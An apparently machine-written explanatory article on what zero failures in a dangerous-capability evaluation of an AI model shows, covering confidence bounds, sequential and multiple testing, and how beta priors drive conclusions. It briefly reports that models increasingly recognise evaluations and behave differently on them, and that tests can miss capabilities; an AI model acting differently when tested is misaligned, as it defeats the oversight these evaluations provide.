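# What zero failures in a dangerous-capability evaluation shows, and how the prior decides it

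## What it means for an evaluation to find zero failures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a computer network or producing a biological weapon. In a red-team exercise, people or automated programs act as attackers to search for dangerous behaviour. AI developers run both before they release a model, and sometimes neither finds a failure. For example, testers might make 1,000 attempts without the model once doing the dangerous thing. The conclusion someone can draw from this depends on how many attempts the testers made, what kind of attempts they were, and what that person assumed about the model beforehand. When failures are rare, that assumption can affect the conclusion more than the test does.

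### The tests and the people who run them

In capability evaluations, testers usually give each model the same set of tasks and score the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a red team can instead design its inputs for the particular system it is testing, for instance by looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety restrictions.

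A dangerous capability differs from misalignment, which is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that is dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. Capability testers therefore want to know what a particular person or group could do with a model that they could not do before.

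Developers test their own models and also bring in outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often work under tight limits. Many can only send prompts and read the replies, with no view of the model's internal workings, and they get only a few days when they might want weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limits restrict how many attempts an evaluator can make and how much effort goes into each one.

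### What counts as a failure, and what counts as a trial

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a failure is a trial in which the model does the dangerous thing the testers are looking for. The word comes from reliability engineering, and it causes confusion here because a failure means the model succeeded at the task. For example, if testers ask a model to break into a practice server and it does, the evaluation records a failure. A clean result is an evaluation with no failures.

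An evaluation can find zero failures for different reasons. One model might refuse every request for help with a weapon, while another might try every time and get the chemistry wrong. Both score 0 out of 1,000, even though the first may have knowledge that the second lacks.

A trial is whatever unit the testers count, whether a prompt, a single response, an attempt at a task or a whole red-team campaign. If testers collect five responses to each of 200 prompts, they can report either 1,000 clean responses or 200 clean prompts, and the larger figure sounds like five times the evidence. The problem is worse in red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, shaping each one by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed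 and nothing carried over.

The failure rate, p, is the probability of a failure on one trial. Kaur argues that p depends on the test procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model, because the same model will show a different rate if the testers change their method of attack or their rule for scoring an answer as harmful.

### How a clean result enters a release decision

Many developers have published policies that tie a model's release to its test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without new protections. Nine also state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. A company usually defines a threshold, then runs evaluations to check whether the model has reached it. The company must add safeguards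 before release if the model has reached the threshold, but not if the evaluations find nothing.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls the equivalent step a "go/no-go decision".

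A finding that a model falls below a threshold has practical consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places three new models at High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity for its then-unreleased model Astra. Developers want to use clean evaluation results to rule out capabilities.

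Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of relying on fixed tests. This gives a company more room for judgement, but clean results still serve as evidence in the argument. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify the premise this evidence usually depends on: if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm by using that capability.

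### Three claims that people rest on a clean result

That premise runs together several claims that need different evidence.

The most modest conclusion from zero failures is that the failure rate on this test is below some threshold, say 1 in 100. This conclusion covers further trials with the same version of the model, prompts from the same source, and the same scoring rule. A clean result is direct evidence for it, and the analyst needs to add only some account of how the trials relate to one another.

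A release decision usually requires a stronger claim, that few or no failures will occur in deployment. To support that claim, the analyst has to assume that the test resembles real use. Kaur shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption with a simple construction. Suppose a model fails on only one type of request, which hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of what users send. The model could then pass the test and fail almost constantly in deployment. Without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean result puts no upper limit on the deployment failure rate. Real cases are presumably milder, but Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as evaluations and to behave differently on them.

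A clean result also does not prove that the model lacks the capability. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a run of unsuccessful attempts may only show that the testers did not find the right approach, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative. Barnett and Thiergart give an example. On a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A thousand clean trials are therefore evidence against a capability only to the extent that the test would have brought it out if the model had it.

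Either of these claims can be true without the other. A model may have a capability and almost never use it in deployment, because it refuses or because nobody asks. It may also have a very low failure rate on a test whose prompts are nothing like an attacker's.

### The simplest model of a clean result

The simplest model of an evaluation with 0 failures in 1,000 trials assumes that every trial has the same failure rate p and that the outcome of one trial has no effect on any other. Engineers have long used this model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes both assumptions about the demands on a self-driving system, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes assuming an equal failure probability on every run as the simple approach to tests that a product must pass without failure.

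The formula follows in a line or two. If a trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. Two independent trials both pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n trials, the probability of a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table below shows what different failure rates give when n = 1,000. The last column is the number of failures to expect over 10 million uses of the model if the same rate holds, which is often a generous assumption.

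| True failure rate p | Chance of 0 failures in 1,000 trials | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100,000 |

A model that fails in 1% of trials would almost never get through 1,000 of them without a failure, so finding zero failures in that many trials almost rules out that rate.

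The models in the top three rows, which fail never, once in 100,000 trials and once in 10,000, would all very probably produce zero failures in 1,000 trials. The testers can't tell from this result which one they have, although the consequences in deployment would be very different. The result has a probability of 100% if the model never fails and 99% if it fails once in 100,000 trials. That difference is hardly a reason to prefer p = 0, even though zero is the standard estimate (failures divided by trials, or 0/1,000) and the value that makes the result most probable.

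Running more trials makes rarer failures easier to detect, but a test can still miss failures that are rare enough. Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 10,000 trials without a failure about 90% of the time, and 100,000 trials about 37% of the time. These figures assume that the trials are independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model is likely to treat such prompts alike. This makes a clean result more probable at any given failure rate above zero, so the result tends to show less than the table suggests.

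### Bayes' rule

If the data cannot show which of these failure rates is right, anyone who favors one must be relying on something else. Bayes' rule makes this explicit as the prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before the test. The probability after the test, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior multiplied by how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true.

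For comparing two hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither hypothesis.

Suppose for simplicity that a model's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 trials ("risky") or 1 in 100,000 ("safer"). According to the table, the probability of a clean result is about 37% if the model is risky and 99% if it is safer. The likelihood ratio is 0.37, so a clean result cuts the odds that the model is risky to a little over a third of what they were.

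Two assessors can accept the same result, reason correctly from it, and still disagree about whether to release the model. In this example, one assessor began 90% sure that the model was risky. The result lowers her odds from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, so she is still 77% sure. The other began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and ends at about 4%. If the rule for release were that the model must be less than 5% likely to be risky, he would release it and she would not.

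If the comparison is instead between "fails once in 100,000 trials" and "never fails", the likelihood ratio after 1,000 trials with zero failures is 0.99. An assessor's belief about which is true should therefore barely change.

### Three families of answer

Statisticians handle this dependence on the prior in different ways, each of which obliges the analyst to settle something before the results come in.

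A frequentist uses no prior and reports an upper bound on the failure rate p at a confidence level chosen in advance. At 95% confidence, the bound is the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a clean result, which is roughly 3/n, or 0.3% for the 1,000 trials. A Bayesian states a prior over all possible values of p, updates it on the clean result and reports the probability that p is below whatever threshold matters. An analyst who uses imprecise probability works with a set of priors instead of one and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give.

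Software engineers have faced this choice when assessing safety-critical programs, which usually must pass a run of tests with no failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) contrasts the frequentist confidence statement with the Bayesian posterior. It also describes a method in which assessors specify only the parts of a prior that they can justify with evidence from before the tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also requires only a partial prior. Assessors state the probability that the software contains no faults and the probability that its failure rate lies in each of several intervals. Within each interval, the calculation places the probability at the point that gives the least favourable conclusion about the software, so assessors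 need not specify how it is spread.

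## The rule of three and other confidence bounds

The frequentist's 95% upper bound follows directly from the formula for the probability of a clean result, (1 − p)ⁿ.

### Deriving the bound

To find the bound, set the probability of a clean result equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 clean trials this gives 0.299%, or about 1 failure in 334 trials.

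The shortcut 3/n comes from taking logarithms of the first line, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. Both approximations raise the result, so the rule of three always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
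| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

Testers can also start from a threshold and work out how many clean trials would bring the bound below it. The answer is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Kaur gives the same figures for AI red-teaming:

| Threshold | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

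Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to two short papers, one by Louis in *The American Statistician* (1981) and one for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). Statisticians needed a special rule because the textbook formula for a confidence interval estimates the uncertainty from the observed failure rate. When that rate is zero, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that p is zero.

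Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example concerned a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had been tried on 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to conclude at 95% confidence that the new agent was safer.

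The exact bound is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when a test finds failures. For k failures, the upper bound is the highest p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is at least 5%. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. Suppose a tester runs many evaluations of 1,000 trials, some with no failures and some with at least one, and each time computes the upper bound from the number of failures. The true failure rate will be above the reported bound in at most 5% of these evaluations, whatever the true failure rates are.

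*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as graders, includes a short proof that the true rate lies above the bound less than 5% of the time. This happens only when there are so few failures that, at the true rate, the chance of seeing that many or fewer was below 5%.

The actual error rate depends on p. For a model that fails in 0.2% of trials, the bound is never too low, because even a clean result gives a bound of 0.299%. For a model that fails in 0.4% of trials, the bound is too low only when the result is clean, which happens 1.8% of the time. The error rate is close to 5% when p is just above 0.299%.

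The probability that p is below a 95% bound of 0.3% need not be 95%, although people often read the bound that way. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, of which 980 fail in 0.4% of trials and 20 fail in 0.01%. About 18 of the 980 worse models will produce a clean result, and so will about 18 of the 20 better ones. The bound is wrong in only about 18 of the 1,000 evaluations, well within the 5% that the method allows. But about half of the models with clean results have a failure rate above the bound. If the company had tested only models of the better kind, no model with a clean result would have a failure rate above the bound.

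The guarantee covers all evaluations together, but a release decision concerns one model that has already produced a clean result. To calculate the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.3%, evaluators need a prior, which is what they know or assume about how common models with higher failure rates were before the test.

### Whether the method needs a prior

A Bayesian with a particular prior gets exactly the same number as the confidence bound, which complicates the usual argument that confidence bounds avoid this assumption.

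Suppose that after a clean result someone's beliefs about p follow a Beta(1, n) distribution, under which the probability that p is at most x is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95th percentile is the x for which 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.95, which simplifies to (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, the equation that gave the exact bound.

We can find the prior that leads to these beliefs by working backwards with Bayes' rule. The density of Beta(1, n) is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing it by the probability of the clean result, (1 − p)ⁿ, leaves a prior proportional to 1/(1 − p), written Beta(1, 0). This prior gives the most weight to models that almost always fail. Failure rates between 90% and 99% get about 22 times the weight of those between 0 and 10%. The prior is also "improper": its total weight is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution and nobody could hold it as a belief.

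Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, proves the equivalence for bank loans, where a "failure" is a borrower defaulting. The proof holds unless every borrower defaults. He calls the prior conservative but finds that its effect on the answer is moderate. In the running example the effect is tiny, because 1,000 trials without a failure practically rule out high failure rates, and the prior is almost flat over the low rates that remain. A completely flat prior would give a bound of 0.2988% instead of 0.2991%. A prior concentrated on low failure rates could change the bound much more.

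*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) interprets the upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval as the result of a Beta(1, 0) prior and the lower limit as the result of a Beta(0, 1) prior, so neither prior reproduces the whole two-sided interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) instead describes the interval as what remains of a flat-prior interval after removing the prior information.

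The guarantee about repeated use holds for every value of p, so it needs no prior. But the statement "there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.3%" does need one, and anyone who bases it on the rule of three has in effect adopted Beta(1, 0), probably without meaning to.

### Choosing a confidence level

Even without a prior, testers have to make choices that affect the result. One is the confidence level. If α is the accepted rate of error, the bound is approximately −ln(α)/n, and the 3 in the rule of three is simply the value for α = 5%. The same 1,000 clean trials give these bounds:

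| Confidence level | Upper bound after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% |
| 75% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 0.23% |
| 95% | 0.30% |
| 99% | 0.46% |

Researchers use different confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI agents trained by trial and error, uses 90%, at which about 45 clean runs are enough for a threshold of 5%. Kaur uses 95%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sets α at 1%, which corresponds to 99% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% error between a lower and an upper limit, so its upper end is about 3.7/n. Two testers who both report "95%" can therefore give different bounds for the same clean result if one uses a one-sided bound and the other a two-sided interval.

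Banks have argued for years over which confidence level to use. They often have portfolios with almost no defaults, and many use an upper confidence bound as their estimate of the default rate. Tasche quotes a rule from the British regulator that required such a bound but let each firm set the confidence interval. For 1 default among 1,000 borrowers, he calculates upper bounds of 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%. He considers the two lower figures more suitable for pricing loans, although statisticians would not accept such low confidence levels in a test. He turned to Bayesian methods to avoid having to choose a level.

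The banks' practice also shows a problem with treating a bound as an estimate. An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic about one quantity, which can make a calculation that uses it optimistic about another. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gives about 5%.

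*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism, so the combined figure is more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. An analyst who multiplies or adds the bounds for several stages of an attack no longer knows the confidence level of the total.

### Setting a threshold and having enough trials

A release decision needs a threshold to compare the confidence bound with. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, frame this comparison as a one-sided hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis is that the model shows the capability at a rate of at least p₀, the safety threshold. Testers may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if so few failures would have been improbable at p₀. If n trials produce no failures, 95% confidence requires (1 − p₀)ⁿ to be at most 0.05.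 The burden of proof is on whoever wants to show that the capability is absent, and a test with too few trials cannot reject the starting hypothesis.

p₀ has to come from outside the statistics, and engineers in the car industry often take it from human performance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how the international standard ISO 21448 does this for automatic emergency braking. In the standard's example, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Before the test, engineers divide the total distance that vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions, add a safety factor if they want one, and calculate how far the test cars must drive.

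AI developers have no similar accident statistics for most dangerous capabilities. Kaur notes that base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms are contested and largely unmeasured. Company policies set their thresholds as levels of ability, so someone also has to decide what rate on a particular test corresponds to each level. Lowering p₀ from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times as much testing.

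Statisticians call a test underpowered if it has too little chance of establishing a true claim. An evaluation with 100 trials has no chance of establishing that a model fails less than 1% of the time, because even zero failures would not be enough. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing that result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

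The eight public test suites in Kaur's audit contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to support a 1% threshold if there are no failures, but none reaches the 2,995 trials that a 0.1% threshold requires. With no failures, the largest suite would give an upper bound of 0.14%.

A test can be large enough and still be hard for a good model to pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the testers require 2,995 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than the threshold but has a 26% chance of failing the test. The testers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials to keep the same confidence. The same model would pass that longer test about 92% of the time.

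### Deciding when to stop

These calculations assume that testers fix the number of trials in advance. If they check the results along the way and stop when they like them, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose a model fails in exactly 1% of trials and a tester wants to show that its failure rate is lower. At 95% confidence, the tester can require either 0 failures in 299 trials or at most 1 failure in 473. Each rule on its own wrongly passes the model about 5% of the time. But if the tester aims for 299 clean trials and, after a single failure, continues to 473, the chance of wrongly passing the model rises to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. It is worse if the tester discards a failed test and starts over. With up to five separate attempts at 299 clean trials, the model passes about 22% of the time.

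Sequential tests account for checking the results repeatedly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific failure rates after every trial. If these are 1% (too high) and 0.1% (acceptable), the tester keeps a running likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable rate, starting at 1. Each trial without a failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each failure divides it by 10. The tester clears the model if the ratio rises to an upper limit and stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to a lower one. With an upper limit of 20, the tester clears the model after 332 trials if there are no failures, and a single failure adds about 254 more.

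Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But a procedure that clears a model after a set number of clean trials needs at least 299 of them to keep the error rate at 5% for a 1% threshold, because a model whose true rate is exactly 1% would produce any shorter clean run more than 5% of the time. The reduction must therefore be relative to larger fixed tests, such as those that allow a few failures so that good models usually pass.

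The upper limit of 20 is 1 divided by 0.05. If the model's true rate is at or above the threshold, the ratio does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the testing goes on. Statisticians call quantities with this property e-processes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the related idea of e-values to audits in which testers choose each case based on earlier ones and can stop at any point. It notes that common advice to practitioners is to assemble 10 to 50 varied test cases. If every case were an independent trial and none failed, the ordinary 95% bound would be 26% for 10 cases and 6% for 50.

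*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to language-model evaluation, stopping each run once its confidence interval is narrow enough. In its experiments on real evaluation data, the intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset, though the paper limits this finding to the stopping rule it tested. Such methods matter for proposals like *CORE-RL*'s, which recommends starting small and adding trials only while the early results make certification look feasible. That is a sensible way to save money, but the tester then needs a bound that allows for checking the results early.

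### Testing several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one capability. If a model is exactly at the threshold on each of ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance that at least one test does so is about 40%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives this figure for ten independent tests and describes the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This lowers the permitted error for each of the ten tests from 5% to 0.5%. The upper bound after 1,000 clean trials then rises from 0.30% to 0.53%, and clearing a threshold of 1% takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299.

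The Simes correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive for this setting, is less strict. It ranks the tests from strongest result to weakest and applies a tougher standard to the strongest. With ten tests, the strongest result must meet the 0.5% standard if it is the only good one, but it is also enough for all ten to meet the ordinary 5% standard. So 299 trials per capability are enough when all ten have zero failures.

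The correction is unnecessary when the developer makes only one claim, that all ten capabilities are below the threshold. If one of them is not, the tests can all come back clean only if the test for that capability errs, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction matters when a developer clears some capabilities and not others, then drops the safeguards for each one it has cleared. A report that mentions only the clean results from a larger set needs the correction most, but its readers can't apply it without knowing how many tests there were.

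Bonferroni's advantages can justify the extra trials. It works however the tests are related, and *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that it gives valid bounds for every quantity at once and combines easily with sequential monitoring. The Simes correction can let through too many errors when results are negatively correlated, meaning that a low score on one test tends to come with a high score on another. The excess seems to be small. For one standard type of test, *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that when the nominal error rate is 5%, the actual rate is at most 5.147%, regardless of the number of tests.

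*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) describes a procedure that corrects both for testing several failure rates and for checking results as they come in. It clears a capability only after rejecting every combination of hypotheses that includes the one for that capability. With a rejection threshold of 1/α, the procedure keeps the overall chance of a false clearance at or below α, no matter when testers stop.

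## Pseudo-counts: how default priors change the answer

Most Bayesian analysts pick their prior over p from the beta family, partly because updating it takes only addition.

### The beta prior and its update

A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). To update it on a clean result, multiply the density by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of that result:

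p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

After n trials with no failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior, with mean a/(a + b + n). If the test finds k failures instead, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n).

Failures add to a and non-failures add to b, so statisticians call a and b pseudo-counts. Someone who starts with Beta(2, 98) reasons as if they had already seen 2 failures in 100 trials. Pseudo-counts don't have to be whole numbers, and in practice a is often a fraction. The posterior mean is also the probability that the next trial will be a failure.

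### Why more clean trials do not correct a

For rare events, the prior can determine the estimate even after many trials. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, shows why this happens and why people often assume that enough data will outweigh any prior. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate, and the prior's weight, (a + b)/(a + b + n), shrinks as the number of trials n grows. For a Beta(1, 1) prior and 1,000 trials, that weight is only 0.2%. But after zero failures the observed rate adds nothing to the average, so the whole estimate, about 0.1%, comes from the prior.

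When n is much larger than a + b, the posterior mean is close to a/n, so doubling a doubles the estimate. Suppose one analyst uses Beta(1, 1) and another uses Beta(0.5, 0.5). After 1,000 clean trials, their estimates are 0.1% and 0.05%. After a million, they are 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million. The first estimate is still twice the second, and more clean trials won't show which analyst chose the better a.

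The upper percentiles behave the same way. The 95th percentile of the posterior is roughly 3.0/n for a = 1 and 1.9/n for a = 0.5.

Only failures can settle the disagreement. If the same 1,000 trials had produced 20 failures, the two estimates would be 2.10% and 2.05%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, make the point with 75 trials. An analyst who observes 40 successes doesn't need to worry much about the prior, but one who observes 75 has to choose it very carefully. By symmetry, the same care is needed after zero successes.

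### Default priors after 1,000 clean trials

Analysts who do not want to put their own opinions into a calculation usually take one of several common default priors from a textbook.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), also called the Bayes–Laplace prior, gives equal weight to equal intervals of p, so a failure rate between 0 and 1% is as probable as one between 50% and 51%. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, report an argument for it that the historian Stephen Stigler found in Bayes's original paper. According to this argument, if you know nothing about p, then before n trials you should consider every number of failures from 0 to n equally probable, and the uniform prior makes them so.

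The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from a rule that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946. The rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well data can distinguish nearby values of p. For a single trial, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and its square root gives a density with peaks at 0 and 1.

The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no pseudo-counts. Kerman notes that it is the only one of these priors whose posterior mean always equals the observed rate. That is attractive when a test finds some failures, but after zero failures in n trials the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1)/p. The area under this curve near zero is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution and gives no answer. Publishable Stuff (2014), a statistics blog, objects to a similar prior for event counts because observing zero events should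 inform the model, and at least should not break it.

Setting *a* to a tiny positive value does not help much. With a Beta(0.001, 0.001) prior, a single clean trial makes an analyst 98.6% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Kerman proposes a "neutral" prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3). When a test finds at least one failure, this prior leaves p about equally likely to be above or below the observed rate. This does not hold when there are no failures, because the observed rate is then zero and p cannot be below it.

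The table compares these with an informative prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), which Winkler and colleagues fitted to judgements about a medical risk. There is no special reason to think this prior describes an AI model, but it shows how much the choice of prior can change the answer.

| Prior | Chance that p is above 0.1%, before the test | Mean after 0 in 1,000 | 95th percentile after | Chance that p is above 0.1%, after |
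|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 99.9% | 0.100% | 0.299% | 37% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 98% | 0.050% | 0.192% | 16% |
| Neutral (1/3, 1/3) | 94% | 0.033% | 0.147% | 10% |
| Informative (0.042, 27.96) | 12% | 0.004% | 0.020% | 0.9% |
| Haldane (0, 0) | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Suppose a company will release a model only if there is less than a 5% chance that its failure rate exceeds 0.1%. After 1,000 clean trials, the company could release the model under the informative prior but not under the others. Meeting the 5% standard takes 2,994 clean trials with the uniform prior, about 1,920 with the Jeffreys prior, and about 180 with the informative prior. Choosing the informative prior over the uniform one therefore saves about 2,800 trials.

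Early drug trials have the same problem. Kerman, who worked at the drug company Novartis, notes that companies often base go/no-go decisions on posterior probabilities of this kind, and that the statisticians tend to use a default prior and assume it adds no information.

Gelman and colleagues recommend testing a prior by checking what data it predicts. Before the test began, the chance of finding no failures in 1,000 trials was 1 in 1,001 (about 0.1%) under the uniform prior, 1.8% under the Jeffreys prior, and 86% under the informative prior. If a developer's tests for some capability usually find no failures, and nobody is surprised, then the uniform prior does not describe what its staff believed, though it may still be useful as a convention.

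A clean result also seems very informative under the uniform prior, because it cuts the chance that p exceeds 0.1% from 99.9% to 37%. Much of that drop comes from ruling out failure rates such as 20% or 60%, which few people may have thought likely.

### A uniform prior depends on the scale

The uniform prior treats all failure rates alike only on a linear scale. It puts 90% of its probability on rates between 10% and 100%, and only 0.1% on rates below 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks about risk in powers of ten might prefer to give each factor of ten the same probability. That prior is flat in the logarithm of p, and its density is proportional to 1/p.

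Kass and Wasserman describe this as a basic difficulty with any rule that assigns equal probability to possibilities one cannot tell apart. They illustrate it with the question of whether there is life around the star Sirius. With two possibilities, life or no life, the rule gives life a probability of 1/2. Splitting "no life" into "planets but no life" and "no planets" lowers the probability of life to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything.

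A log-flat prior needs a lowest permitted rate, because without one its total weight near zero is infinite. After a clean result, that cutoff largely determines the answer:

| Lowest rate the prior allows | Mean after 0 in 1,000 | 95th percentile | Chance that p is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.050% | 0.156% | 12% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.016% | 0.079% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0075% | 0.042% | 1.7% |

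The test cannot help an analyst choose among these cutoffs, because a model that fails once in a million trials and one that fails once in a billion will both almost certainly pass. The analyst could meet the 5% standard just by moving the cutoff from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

Some changes of scale barely affect the estimate. Suppose testers count red-team campaigns of 100 independent attempts each, and put a uniform prior on the chance that a campaign finds a failure. This is equivalent to a Beta(1, 100) prior on the chance that a single attempt does. After 1,000 clean attempts, the posterior mean is 0.091%, close to the 0.100% from a uniform prior on single attempts. The change of unit raised b from 1 to 100 but left a at 1. The log-flat prior gives much lower figures because it concentrates probability near zero, as a beta prior does when a is small.

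Jeffreys designed his rule to give the same beliefs about the failure rate on any scale, whether the analyst works with p, its logarithm or the odds. It does this by making the prior depend on the form of the test. Gelman and colleagues point out that nearly all default priors depend on the expected data in some similar way. This is in tension with the idea that a prior should contain only what the analyst knew before thinking about the test.

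They also show that a uniform prior can mislead badly when the true effect is small. A published study of about 3,000 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. With a uniform prior on the difference, which makes large differences as plausible as small ones, the data imply a 99.2% chance that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the human sex ratio is very stable, and known differences between groups are about half a percentage point or less. With a prior based on that knowledge, the best estimate of the difference falls to 0.007 percentage points.

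### Winkler and colleagues on being candid

Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts who observe zero failures should replace default priors with priors based on what they know. Their main example is the contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients.

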